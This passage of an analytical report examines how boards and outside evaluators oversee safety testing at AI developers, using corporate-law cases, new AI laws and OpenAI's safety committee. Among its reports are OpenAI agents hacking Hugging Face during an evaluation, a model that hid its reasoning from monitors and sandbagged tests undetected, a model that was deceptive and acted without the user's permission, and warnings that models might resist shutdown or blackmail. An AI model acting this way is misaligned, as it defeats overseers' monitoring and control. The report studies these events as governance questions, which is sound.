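METR does not accept payment for assessing developers' risks, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it accepts access and computing from them. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the Hugging Face inquiry, according to a LessWrong commenter. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, but METR could not have done the work without the transcripts, which only OpenAI could provide. Relying on a developer for access can give an evaluator some of the same reasons to be tactful as relying on it for money.

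An evaluator also has a reputation to protect. METR would be much less useful to everyone, including OpenAI, if people stopped believing it, so it has a reason to be candid. The Gujarat auditors lacked that reason because their clients wanted convenient readings and hardly anyone else looked at the results. Reputation is a weaker safeguard when the public sees only a summary, because readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problems or played them down.

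### Is this employee-level access?

Several critics think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made two main complaints to NPR, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

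Without the messages, an evaluator would struggle to show why a team had published the lower of two scores. The restriction on conversations could matter even more, since OpenAI's directors learned about the GPT-4 test in India from an employee.

thezvi also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he sees as the main job of an embedded evaluator. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the narrow scope, calls the projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

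OpenAI had also recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three have an obvious grievance, and the dismissals may have been justified. But even if OpenAI never removes an evaluator, its staff may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

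OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims.

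The company also has a legitimate worry about secrets, since evaluators may work with several developers. CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. This could justify escorts, company laptops and a ban on copying files. It is a weaker argument for letting the company choose which employees an evaluator may speak to, because an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can keep a conversation secret as easily as a transcript.

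### What a safety committee could change

The critics mostly want evaluators to see more, but directors also have to decide whom the evaluators work for. OpenAI is not known to have given its safety committee a role in choosing the four organisations or a right to receive their unredacted reports. Even if an evaluator had full access to Slack, the most important paragraph of its report might reach the directors only in a management briefing. Anthropic's managers have less control over outside reviews of risk reports, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers.

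The simplest change would be for the safety committee to sign the evaluator's contract. The contract could guarantee access for a fixed period, say two years, so that managers could not punish an unwelcome finding by ending the visits. The committee would receive the full report, and management would propose redactions only for the public version. Managers could still raise security concerns, but they would have to justify each redaction to the directors.

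A committee could also borrow the repeat checks from Gujarat. If a second team had a 20% chance of repeating each test, and the first evaluator had been lenient with the developer in ten of them, the second team would repeat at least one of the ten about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One lower score would prove little, because scores depend so much on elicitation. But if the first evaluator's scores were repeatedly lower than the second team's, the committee would have good reason to ask why, and to look for a better evaluator whether the cause was leniency or lack of skill.

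Random assignment would be harder to copy. The lottery in Gujarat could draw on dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test an advanced AI model for deception, and they specialise in different methods. A developer that drew Goodfire for a test of virology knowledge would get an independent checker with the wrong expertise. Schuett notes that METR does not consider itself an auditor. Until the field grows, a committee will probably have to use its judgment to choose evaluators, which is another reason to appoint directors who understand these tests.

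## What do law and voluntary agreements require of directors?

Directors of Delaware companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond to its warnings. Delaware company law does not require a safety committee to choose outside evaluators or read test logs.

### The duty of oversight

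Lawyers call a lawsuit over this duty a Caremark claim, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million because of its payments to doctors who had referred patients to it. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have prevented the payments to doctors. In 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement and explained when directors could be liable for failing to notice wrongdoing. The court called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

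Shareholders can make such a claim by arguing either that the directors never set up a system for learning about a serious risk, or that they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court made it easier to sue a board that had no system for monitoring compliance. The case followed a listeria outbreak that killed three people and was caused by products from Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee (Willkie, 2019). According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court held that if a board makes no effort to stay informed about a compliance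 issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, a judge can infer that it did not act in good faith. Food safety fits that description at a company that sells only ice cream.

Most claims still fail at the start. The right to sue belongs to the company, so shareholders must first show that its directors could not decide impartially whether to sue. This usually means showing that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Shareholders need specific facts to show this before they can question anyone under oath, so they rely heavily on documents they obtain from the company.

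A director who is too close to someone at risk of liability also doesn't count as impartial. The court in the Blue Bell case said judges must give weight to friendships. This approach is more realistic than the formal definition of independence in most of the accounting studies.

### Clovis Oncology

In 2014, the drug company Clovis Oncology had no products on the market. Its best hope was rociletinib, a lung cancer drug in a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year, but AstraZeneca was testing a rival drug, Tagrisso. Doctors and investors would compare the two by their response rates, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Shareholders said that under the rules Clovis had chosen for its trial, a response counted only if a second scan confirmed it.

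The shareholders alleged that Clovis inflated its public figures with unconfirmed responses, and that its directors could see this in their board papers. The table shows the main figures in their complaint, as the judge summarised it in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019).

| Date | Response rate inside the company | Response rate in public |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | Directors saw 58%, and heard that the figure would improve once patients had second and third scans | 58% |
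| November and December 2014 | Directors read that it would fall below 60%, and possibly below 50% | 67% |
| April 2015 | Directors saw rates between 37.1% and 53.3% for different groups of patients | 59%, in a medical journal |
| July 2015 | Managers received a final figure of 42% | 60%, in a prospectus that every director signed |
| October and November 2015 | Directors saw 46%, labelled as a mixture of confirmed and unconfirmed responses | 60% |
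| 16 November 2015 | Clovis had already given the regulator a confirmed rate of 28–34% | 28–34% |

In 2014, the directors also saw a report that only 80% of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed. If all the responses behind the 58% were unconfirmed, the confirmed rate would have been about 46%. A director could have inferred from this that the published figure was probably too high, but not by how much.

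The shareholders made a similar complaint about side effects. In April 2014, the board received a report that 6.2% of patients had suffered a severe heart rhythm disturbance, but the company kept describing the side effects as manageable.

Clovis raised $287 million from investors in September 2014 and more than $316 million in July 2015. When it finally published the confirmed response rate, its share price fell by 70%, a loss of more than $1 billion. It gave up its application for approval the following May.

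Slights saw little prospect of proving that the board had no reporting system, since one of its committees oversaw compliance with drug regulations and the directors discussed the trial at every meeting. But he let the shareholders pursue their claim that the directors had knowingly ignored warnings. Several directors had run drug or biotechnology companies, and one was a Harvard medical professor who had led clinical trials, so it was hard for them to claim that they did not know what "unconfirmed" meant.

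The court never found that the directors had acted in bad faith. It was ruling on their motion to dismiss, when a judge has to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations are true. The directors argued that the regulator accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results, and Slights acknowledged that they might be able to prove it. He also warned that the shareholders could struggle to show that the board's inaction had caused their losses, because the drug may not have worked.

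Of the leading oversight cases, Clovis is the closest to the problem of a flattering system card. A director who sees a score of 63 in the board papers but only 52 in the draft card is in much the same position as Clovis's directors allegedly were. But Clovis had committed to a standard method of counting responses, which made the discrepancy easier to recognise. An AI developer could say the lower score came from an equally valid test.

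### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Boeing's directors allegedly received so little information about safety that they had little to ignore. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued the directors over the billions of dollars the crashes cost the company.

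According to their complaint, the board had five standing committees from 2011 until August 2019, and none was assigned to oversee aircraft safety. The audit committee was responsible for risk in general but focused on financial risk. It allegedly never mentioned 737 MAX safety between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. A former director had said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

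Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, ruled that the shareholders could sue the directors on both grounds. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the first ground applied to the period before the first crash, when the board allegedly had no system for overseeing safety, and the second to the period between the two crashes, when it allegedly ignored warnings. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing the officers itself. She also dismissed a claim about the terms of the chief executive's departure.

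This too was a decision on a motion to dismiss, and the parties agreed to settle two months later, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Boeing received $237.5 million under the settlement. It also set up an independent committee on aerospace safety, required regular reports to that committee, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

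Those changes helped the directors win the next case. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, causing eight minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again. This time they could not say that the board had no information about safety, so they argued that it had ignored dozens of warnings in its own papers. The list of warnings took up 95 pages of their complaint.

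Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August 2026. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Many of the supposed warnings concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. She called the warnings yellow flags rather than red ones, and was concerned that the shareholders were treating thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

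In 2023, directors received a warning that was closer to the accident. They read that efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying steps as complete had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because the same report described what managers were doing about the problem.

This ruling should reassure directors of AI developers who worry that asking for more evaluation data will expose them to lawsuits. But it shows how little a board has to achieve to satisfy the duty of oversight. If managers told a safety committee every year that elicitation was still weak but they were working on it, the directors would probably not be liable even if the next system card were badly misleading.

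### How the duty applies to safety evaluations

A court would probably treat dangerous capabilities as a central risk for a company such as Anthropic, which sells little besides access to its models. But a board with a safety committee and regular briefings has probably done enough to defeat a claim that it had no reporting system. The duty of oversight therefore gives directors a good reason to create a committee, but a much weaker reason to give it access to raw evaluation data.

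Shareholders could instead claim that directors ignored a warning, but only if the directors had received one. In the earlier example, directors who knew only that experts had placed the model below High would have a strong defence, while those who had seen the 63 might not. This gives a cautious director some reason to prefer the summary. But directors who deliberately stay uninformed may be acting in bad faith, although shareholders would find that hard to prove.

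The duty also protects the company rather than the public. Shareholders have to show that the directors' failure harmed the company, and any damages go to the company. If a developer publishes only the score of 52 and nobody discovers the other score, the company has lost nothing. Even if the other score comes out, people injured by a dangerous model cannot bring this claim unless they own shares.

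Directors can choose to accept a business risk, but they cannot knowingly let the company break the law. Slights noted that Delaware courts are more willing to find directors liable when a board fails to monitor compliance with a legal requirement. A flattering system card might once have counted as a business decision about what to tell customers, but new AI safety laws have made it harder to see it that way.

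The duty differs among leading developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas allows listed companies to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. Few shareholders could meet a 3% minimum at a company as large as SpaceX.

### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most direct rule on selective reporting. Developers of the most advanced models may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about their own management of that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety policies. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

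Large developers must publish a safety policy and, with each new advanced model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If a developer removes something to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe and justify the cut as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The California attorney general could therefore compare the two versions in a dispute.

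Publishing only the first run's score of 52 could break this law. Help with a biological weapon falls within its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer could argue that it believed the first run was the fairer test. This argument would be more convincing if the developer had written down its reasons before seeing the second score.

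The law gives directors very few duties. The published policy must describe internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the company chooses those practices. The clearest provision about directors concerns whistleblowers. Large developers must give staff who assess serious risks an anonymous reporting channel, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about it.

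Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. At revenue of $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A finding that the company had misled the public about a weapons test would probably hurt it far more through lost trust, and could support other lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of California's model. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York does not require a board safety committee.

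Illinois goes further than other states because SB 315 requires safety audits as well as transparency, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An audit could help directors a great deal if the auditor compares the system card with the full log and reports to them directly. If managers choose the auditor and receive the report first, the audit would have some of the weaknesses of the old system in Gujarat. The firm also reports that California passed further laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers corporate governance and outside evaluation.

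The European Union is more specific about boards. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation. They can meet the oversight requirement by assigning oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Someone must also provide assurance by checking whether the company's risk management is adequate. The code suggests a head of internal audit with a supporting unit, much as Schuett proposes, and outside checks where appropriate.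 The company must give everyone with these responsibilities access to information and enough money, staff and computing power.

That last requirement could give a safety committee a good argument for seeing the test logs, although the code does not specify how much access is enough. The developer also has to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but it has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code therefore informs directors and the regulator more than the public. A developer that breaks the underlying Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI.

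### When a developer sells shares to the public

Securities law requires more of directors than the duty of oversight does, at least when a company first sells its shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue directors without proving bad faith if the statement was materially false or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. To escape liability, an outside director generally has to show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true.

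Anthropic's directors have faced this kind of liability since the company listed in November 2026. If the prospectus had described its safety tests as thorough when managers knew of serious gaps, a director who had relied on a short briefing might struggle to show that they had investigated reasonably. A director who had asked someone independent to check the logs would be in a much better position.

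However, the false or missing fact must be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. A score that could delay a flagship model by months is likely to qualify, but a finding that the model sometimes flatters its users may not, even if it matters to the public.

System cards are not normally part of a registration statement, so Rule 10b-5 would usually apply to them instead. It covers misleading statements connected with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies such as OpenAI. But investors have to show that the company intended to deceive them or was at least reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company can break this rule by telling a half-truth, but not by silence alone. A developer would probably be safe under the rule if it published no virology score, but might not be if it published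 the 52 as the result of its best efforts and left out the 63.

A developer cannot always protect itself by presenting its conclusion as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court said that an honest opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. "We believe the model is below the threshold" implies that the company has investigated properly. If the company had stopped testing when it got a convenient score, investors might have a legal claim.

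General warnings give a company some protection against claims that it misled investors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that its models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail, and that it might not have time to evaluate new models properly. An investor who read this could hardly claim to have thought the technology was safe. But a company can still mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for telling them that its risks had not materially changed when it had already discovered a flaw exposing users' private data.

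Clovis shows how expensive misleading test results can be. The company settled one investor lawsuit for $142 million in cash and shares. To resolve a Securities and Exchange Commission case, it paid a $20 million penalty, its chief executive paid $250,000, and its former finance chief paid $100,000 and gave up $454,154 he had made from selling shares. The independent directors paid none of these penalties, which may limit how much the case deters other boards.

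Investors can also win an early ruling on disclosure when an oversight claim fails. A federal court had already allowed related securities claims to proceed when Zurn dismissed the oversight claims over the door plug, and she noted that one of the securities lawsuits was still pending.

The threat of lawsuits could nevertheless make system cards less informative. A developer's lawyers may worry that an investor could later call any published score misleading, and advise replacing scores with general warnings. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring a summary of the results, but it gives developers wide discretion over how much detail to include.

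### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the signatories agreed to.

The company must monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that they break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor or evaluator, and ensures that the company deals with what they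 find.

The accord could make a real difference at Google, Meta and xAI, whose safety frameworks gave the board no clear role. It matters less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety committees, although both would now have to send outside evaluators' reports to directors. If OpenAI interprets the accord generously, a report from Apollo or METR could reach its committee without management summarising it first.

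But the accord is short and leaves the hardest questions open. The National Law Review points out that it sets no standards for the auditor's independence, qualifications or methods, and does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord also does not define an independent committee. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg could choose every director the company describes as independent.

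The accord also does not require companies to publish the audit reports. It covers whether a developer's controls work, not whether its system cards are accurate, so a company could comply fully and still publish a flattering card.

The accord has no penalty for violations, and no government agency is responsible for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

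They also promised to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, which could eventually give directors a firmer benchmark for tests than management's judgment. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

On 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of the commitments (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they would introduce controls on their models' behaviour. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by that date to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

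Because of the order of these dates, a company that does not yet have a safety committee could hire its auditor a month before the committee first meets, which would leave the choice to managers. The directors could still ask to approve the contract afterwards or replace the auditor the following year, but managers would already have decided what the first audit covers.

Even a voluntary agreement can have legal consequences. If a developer falsely claimed to have carried out the accord's controls, it might break California's ban on misleading statements or deceive its investors. The accord could also strengthen the duty of oversight by giving directors more evidence. If an outside auditor told a safety committee that the company had left unfavourable runs out of a system card, and the directors left the card uncorrected, shareholders could accuse them of ignoring the kind of warning that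 Clovis's directors allegedly ignored.

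## What has board oversight changed at AI developers so far?

Google, Meta and xAI may soon have safety committees under the White House accord, but only OpenAI's has existed long enough to have much of a record. To show that directors made safety reporting more honest, that record would need to include a report they corrected or an adverse finding the company published because they insisted. A release they delayed would be weaker evidence, because directors can delay a release without changing what the company reports about the model.

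A bad result in a system card is not enough to show that the board played any part in publishing it. The researchers who found the result may have wanted to publish it, or a journalist may already have had the story. A board committee can also get a card corrected privately, which leaves no public trace of its involvement.

Executives look better if they say that independent directors supervised them, so their accounts of the directors' role are less reliable evidence than a director's sworn testimony.

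### OpenAI's committee from o1 to the Hugging Face attack

The table covers the main occasions since 2024 when OpenAI's committee acted or could have been expected to act.

| Occasion | What did the committee see? | What did it do? | What did OpenAI make public? | Who describes the committee's part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of o1, September 2024 | The launch criteria and safety test results | Reviewed them | A system card for o1-preview | OpenAI |
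| Unnamed releases before May 2026 | Not known | Formally requested two delays and often asked for more data | Not known | Kolter, in court |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Regular briefings on new security controls | Oversaw OpenAI's review | A technical report | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | A system card and a safety overview, with one clearly adverse finding | Nobody |
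| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Its reasons for the decision | Nobody |

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed o1, but did not mention any change its members had requested. OpenAI also said in the announcement that the committee "will become" independent, so Altman and the company's technical leaders were probably still members during the review. If so, the o1 review provides little evidence of what independent directors do.

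The two delays that Kolter testified about in May 2026 are the best evidence that the committee has changed anything. The models' names are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the delays improved their system cards. Kolter told O'Brien in 2025 that the committee could request delays "until certain mitigations are met", which suggests that it was more concerned with safeguards than with the accuracy of reports. The testimony came before the summer of 2026, so neither delay can have concerned the later events in the table.

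The committee did not ensure that every prominent model had a system card. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, seven months after announcing that the committee would become independent. The directors may have accepted the company's argument that the model was not at the frontier, or managers may never have consulted them.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the Hugging Face attack "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It was regularly briefing the committee on strict new security controls, which slowed research, and on their effects. A week later, it promised to take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

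OpenAI described the oversight more vaguely once the review was complete. In its technical report of 26 August, it said that the investigation and the fixes had been "subject to review" through its usual safety governance. It explained the committee's purpose but reported no decision or request by its members. The company's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), did not mention the committee. OpenAI's description could mean that directors chose which questions to investigate, or only that they attended some presentations.

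OpenAI published embarrassing findings about the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team noticed the agents' messages in May and that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI conceded that some of these early signals should have led to a faster response.

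The directors may have insisted on this candour, but OpenAI had other reasons for it. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. METR and Redwood were about to publish their own long report on the same day, so a flattering account would have been easy to contradict.

The outside investigators had less freedom to examine the missed warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded both the observation in May and the alert in June. A committee that wanted an independent account of why staff had missed the warnings could have asked for a longer period, but it is not known whether the directors influenced the dates.

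Some warnings may never have reached the directors. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

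The Times had seen the messages, though the employees commented on them anonymously. The passage Marcus quotes mentions only executives, so it is unclear whether the employees also went to the board. If they did not, the committee was relying on briefings from the leaders who had rejected the warnings.

### GPT-6 Astra

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which it then judged sufficient under its Preparedness Framework. The announcement did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, but the committee was probably briefed, because OpenAI had promised in 2024 to brief it on the evaluations for every major release.

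The delay therefore does not show whether the directors demanded it, approved a plan that managers had already made, or only heard about it. The attack had just shown what a less capable model could do without its usual safeguards, so managers had good reasons of their own to wait.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, contained a finding that few customers would welcome: Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing.

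This finding also makes Astra's other results harder to trust. If a model can hide that it is underperforming, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence that it lacks them. OpenAI pointed out that it had mostly found the problem by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, a company that wanted only to reassure the public could have left the finding out of the overview and reported it only deep in the system card.

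Directors might have asked for such prominence, but there are at least two other explanations. OpenAI had researchers who cared about the problem, including Korbak, who had worked on finding its cause. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Information had also published an article two days earlier about concerns over monitoring Astra. After that, OpenAI would have seemed to be hiding the problem if it had said nothing about it.

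The directors could also have questioned some of the favourable results. OpenAI had simulated the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, with bait to tempt the model to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This may show that Astra was much safer, but a director who had read about Astra's hidden reasoning might have asked whether it had recognised the test. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee asked this.

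### Christiano's statement and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee shortly after Astra's release, so he did not take part in approving it as a director. He wrote in a statement the next day that AI developers in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

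He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that other committee members were taking the issues seriously. The headline of Raj's article, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, is harsher on OpenAI than the statement, which blamed the whole industry.

New directors rarely write publicly that their company and its industry are running an unacceptable risk. This one did, which makes him a little more likely to object to a misleading safety report. But he wrote it before doing any work on the committee, so it is evidence of his views, not of the committee's influence.

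About three weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's story, reports that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. It was also better at finishing demanding tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted.

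Both accounts describe the cancellation as the company's decision, explained by an executive, and neither mentions the safety committee. They therefore don't show that Christiano was responsible, although the timing suggests it and this looks like the kind of decision a safety committee exists to make. OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny after saying a few days earlier that its models had accessed US government websites. It also had less to lose by cancelling because it could put its effort into later models that it expected to be more capable.

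The committee may still have influenced the decision, for example if managers expected the directors to refuse the launch. But a cancelled launch is poor evidence that directors intervened if managers sometimes cancel launches on their own.

### A letter to the committee

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October, asked the committee for help in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They also addressed the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and said that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

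Korbak said that OpenAI had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, that this communication had been part of his job, and that the company had put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

Jasmine Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruitment work and later asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

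Korbak believed the real reason for his dismissal was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI denied that the dismissals of the three safety researchers were related to safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company also said the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

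OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. It may be protecting the employees' privacy or its own secrets. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still working out its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, so someone acting in good faith could have broken a rule that managers thought was clear.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise about embedded evaluators, avoid making models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. An unnamed research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. Wang was not convinced and wrote that she would wait to see how that turned out.

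The employees feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which signed one of the November agreements. But OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was already finalising its contracts with outside assessors, so the agreements are not evidence that the letter or the committee changed its plans.

OpenAI's research leaders, rather than the committee, replied publicly to the letter. Directors could examine the dismissals in private without revealing personal details, but it is not known whether they have. They have a strong interest in doing so because staff are one of the few sources who can tell them what a briefing has left out. Balesni, for example, said he had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members. If employees start to think such conversations are dangerous, an engineer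 who knows about both the 52 and the 63 is less likely to mention them to a director.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and risk reports

At Anthropic, the directors' main documented role has been in changing the safety policy. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy then in force required board approval for changes, so the board presumably approved the new one. The approval requirement does not show whether directors asked for amendments or whether the trustees objected.

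Critics can reasonably see this as a board loosening a safety commitment. But the decision could also make Anthropic's reports more candid, because without the pledge the company no longer risks an expensive pause by admitting a weakness.

The board and the Trust can also vote on some risk reports, but having that right is not evidence that directors have used it. They receive the other reports only after executives have approved them, so their comments may not change anything until the next report.

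Anthropic has made several frank admissions in its safety publications, such as the one in 2024 about weak elicitation. A reader could credit the directors with any of these admissions only by knowing what the draft said before the directors saw it.

The company's safety and risk committee is too new to have prompted the 2024 admission of an embarrassing gap in its testing. A developer can therefore report such a gap without this kind of committee, although the full board may have encouraged the admission.

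### Google, Meta and xAI

Directors' influence is harder to trace at Google, Meta and xAI, because their safety frameworks gave the board no clear part in evaluations. At OpenAI, an outsider can at least ask what the committee did with a briefing it was due to receive. Board charters or minutes at the other three companies might show that directors did more.

xAI and Google have nonetheless published results that count against them, such as Grok 4.1's greater deceptiveness and Gemini 3.1 Pro's worse cybersecurity scores in Deep Think mode. Neither company had a publicly defined safety committee to insist on this. Researchers' professional standards, or a wish to look credible, may have been enough.

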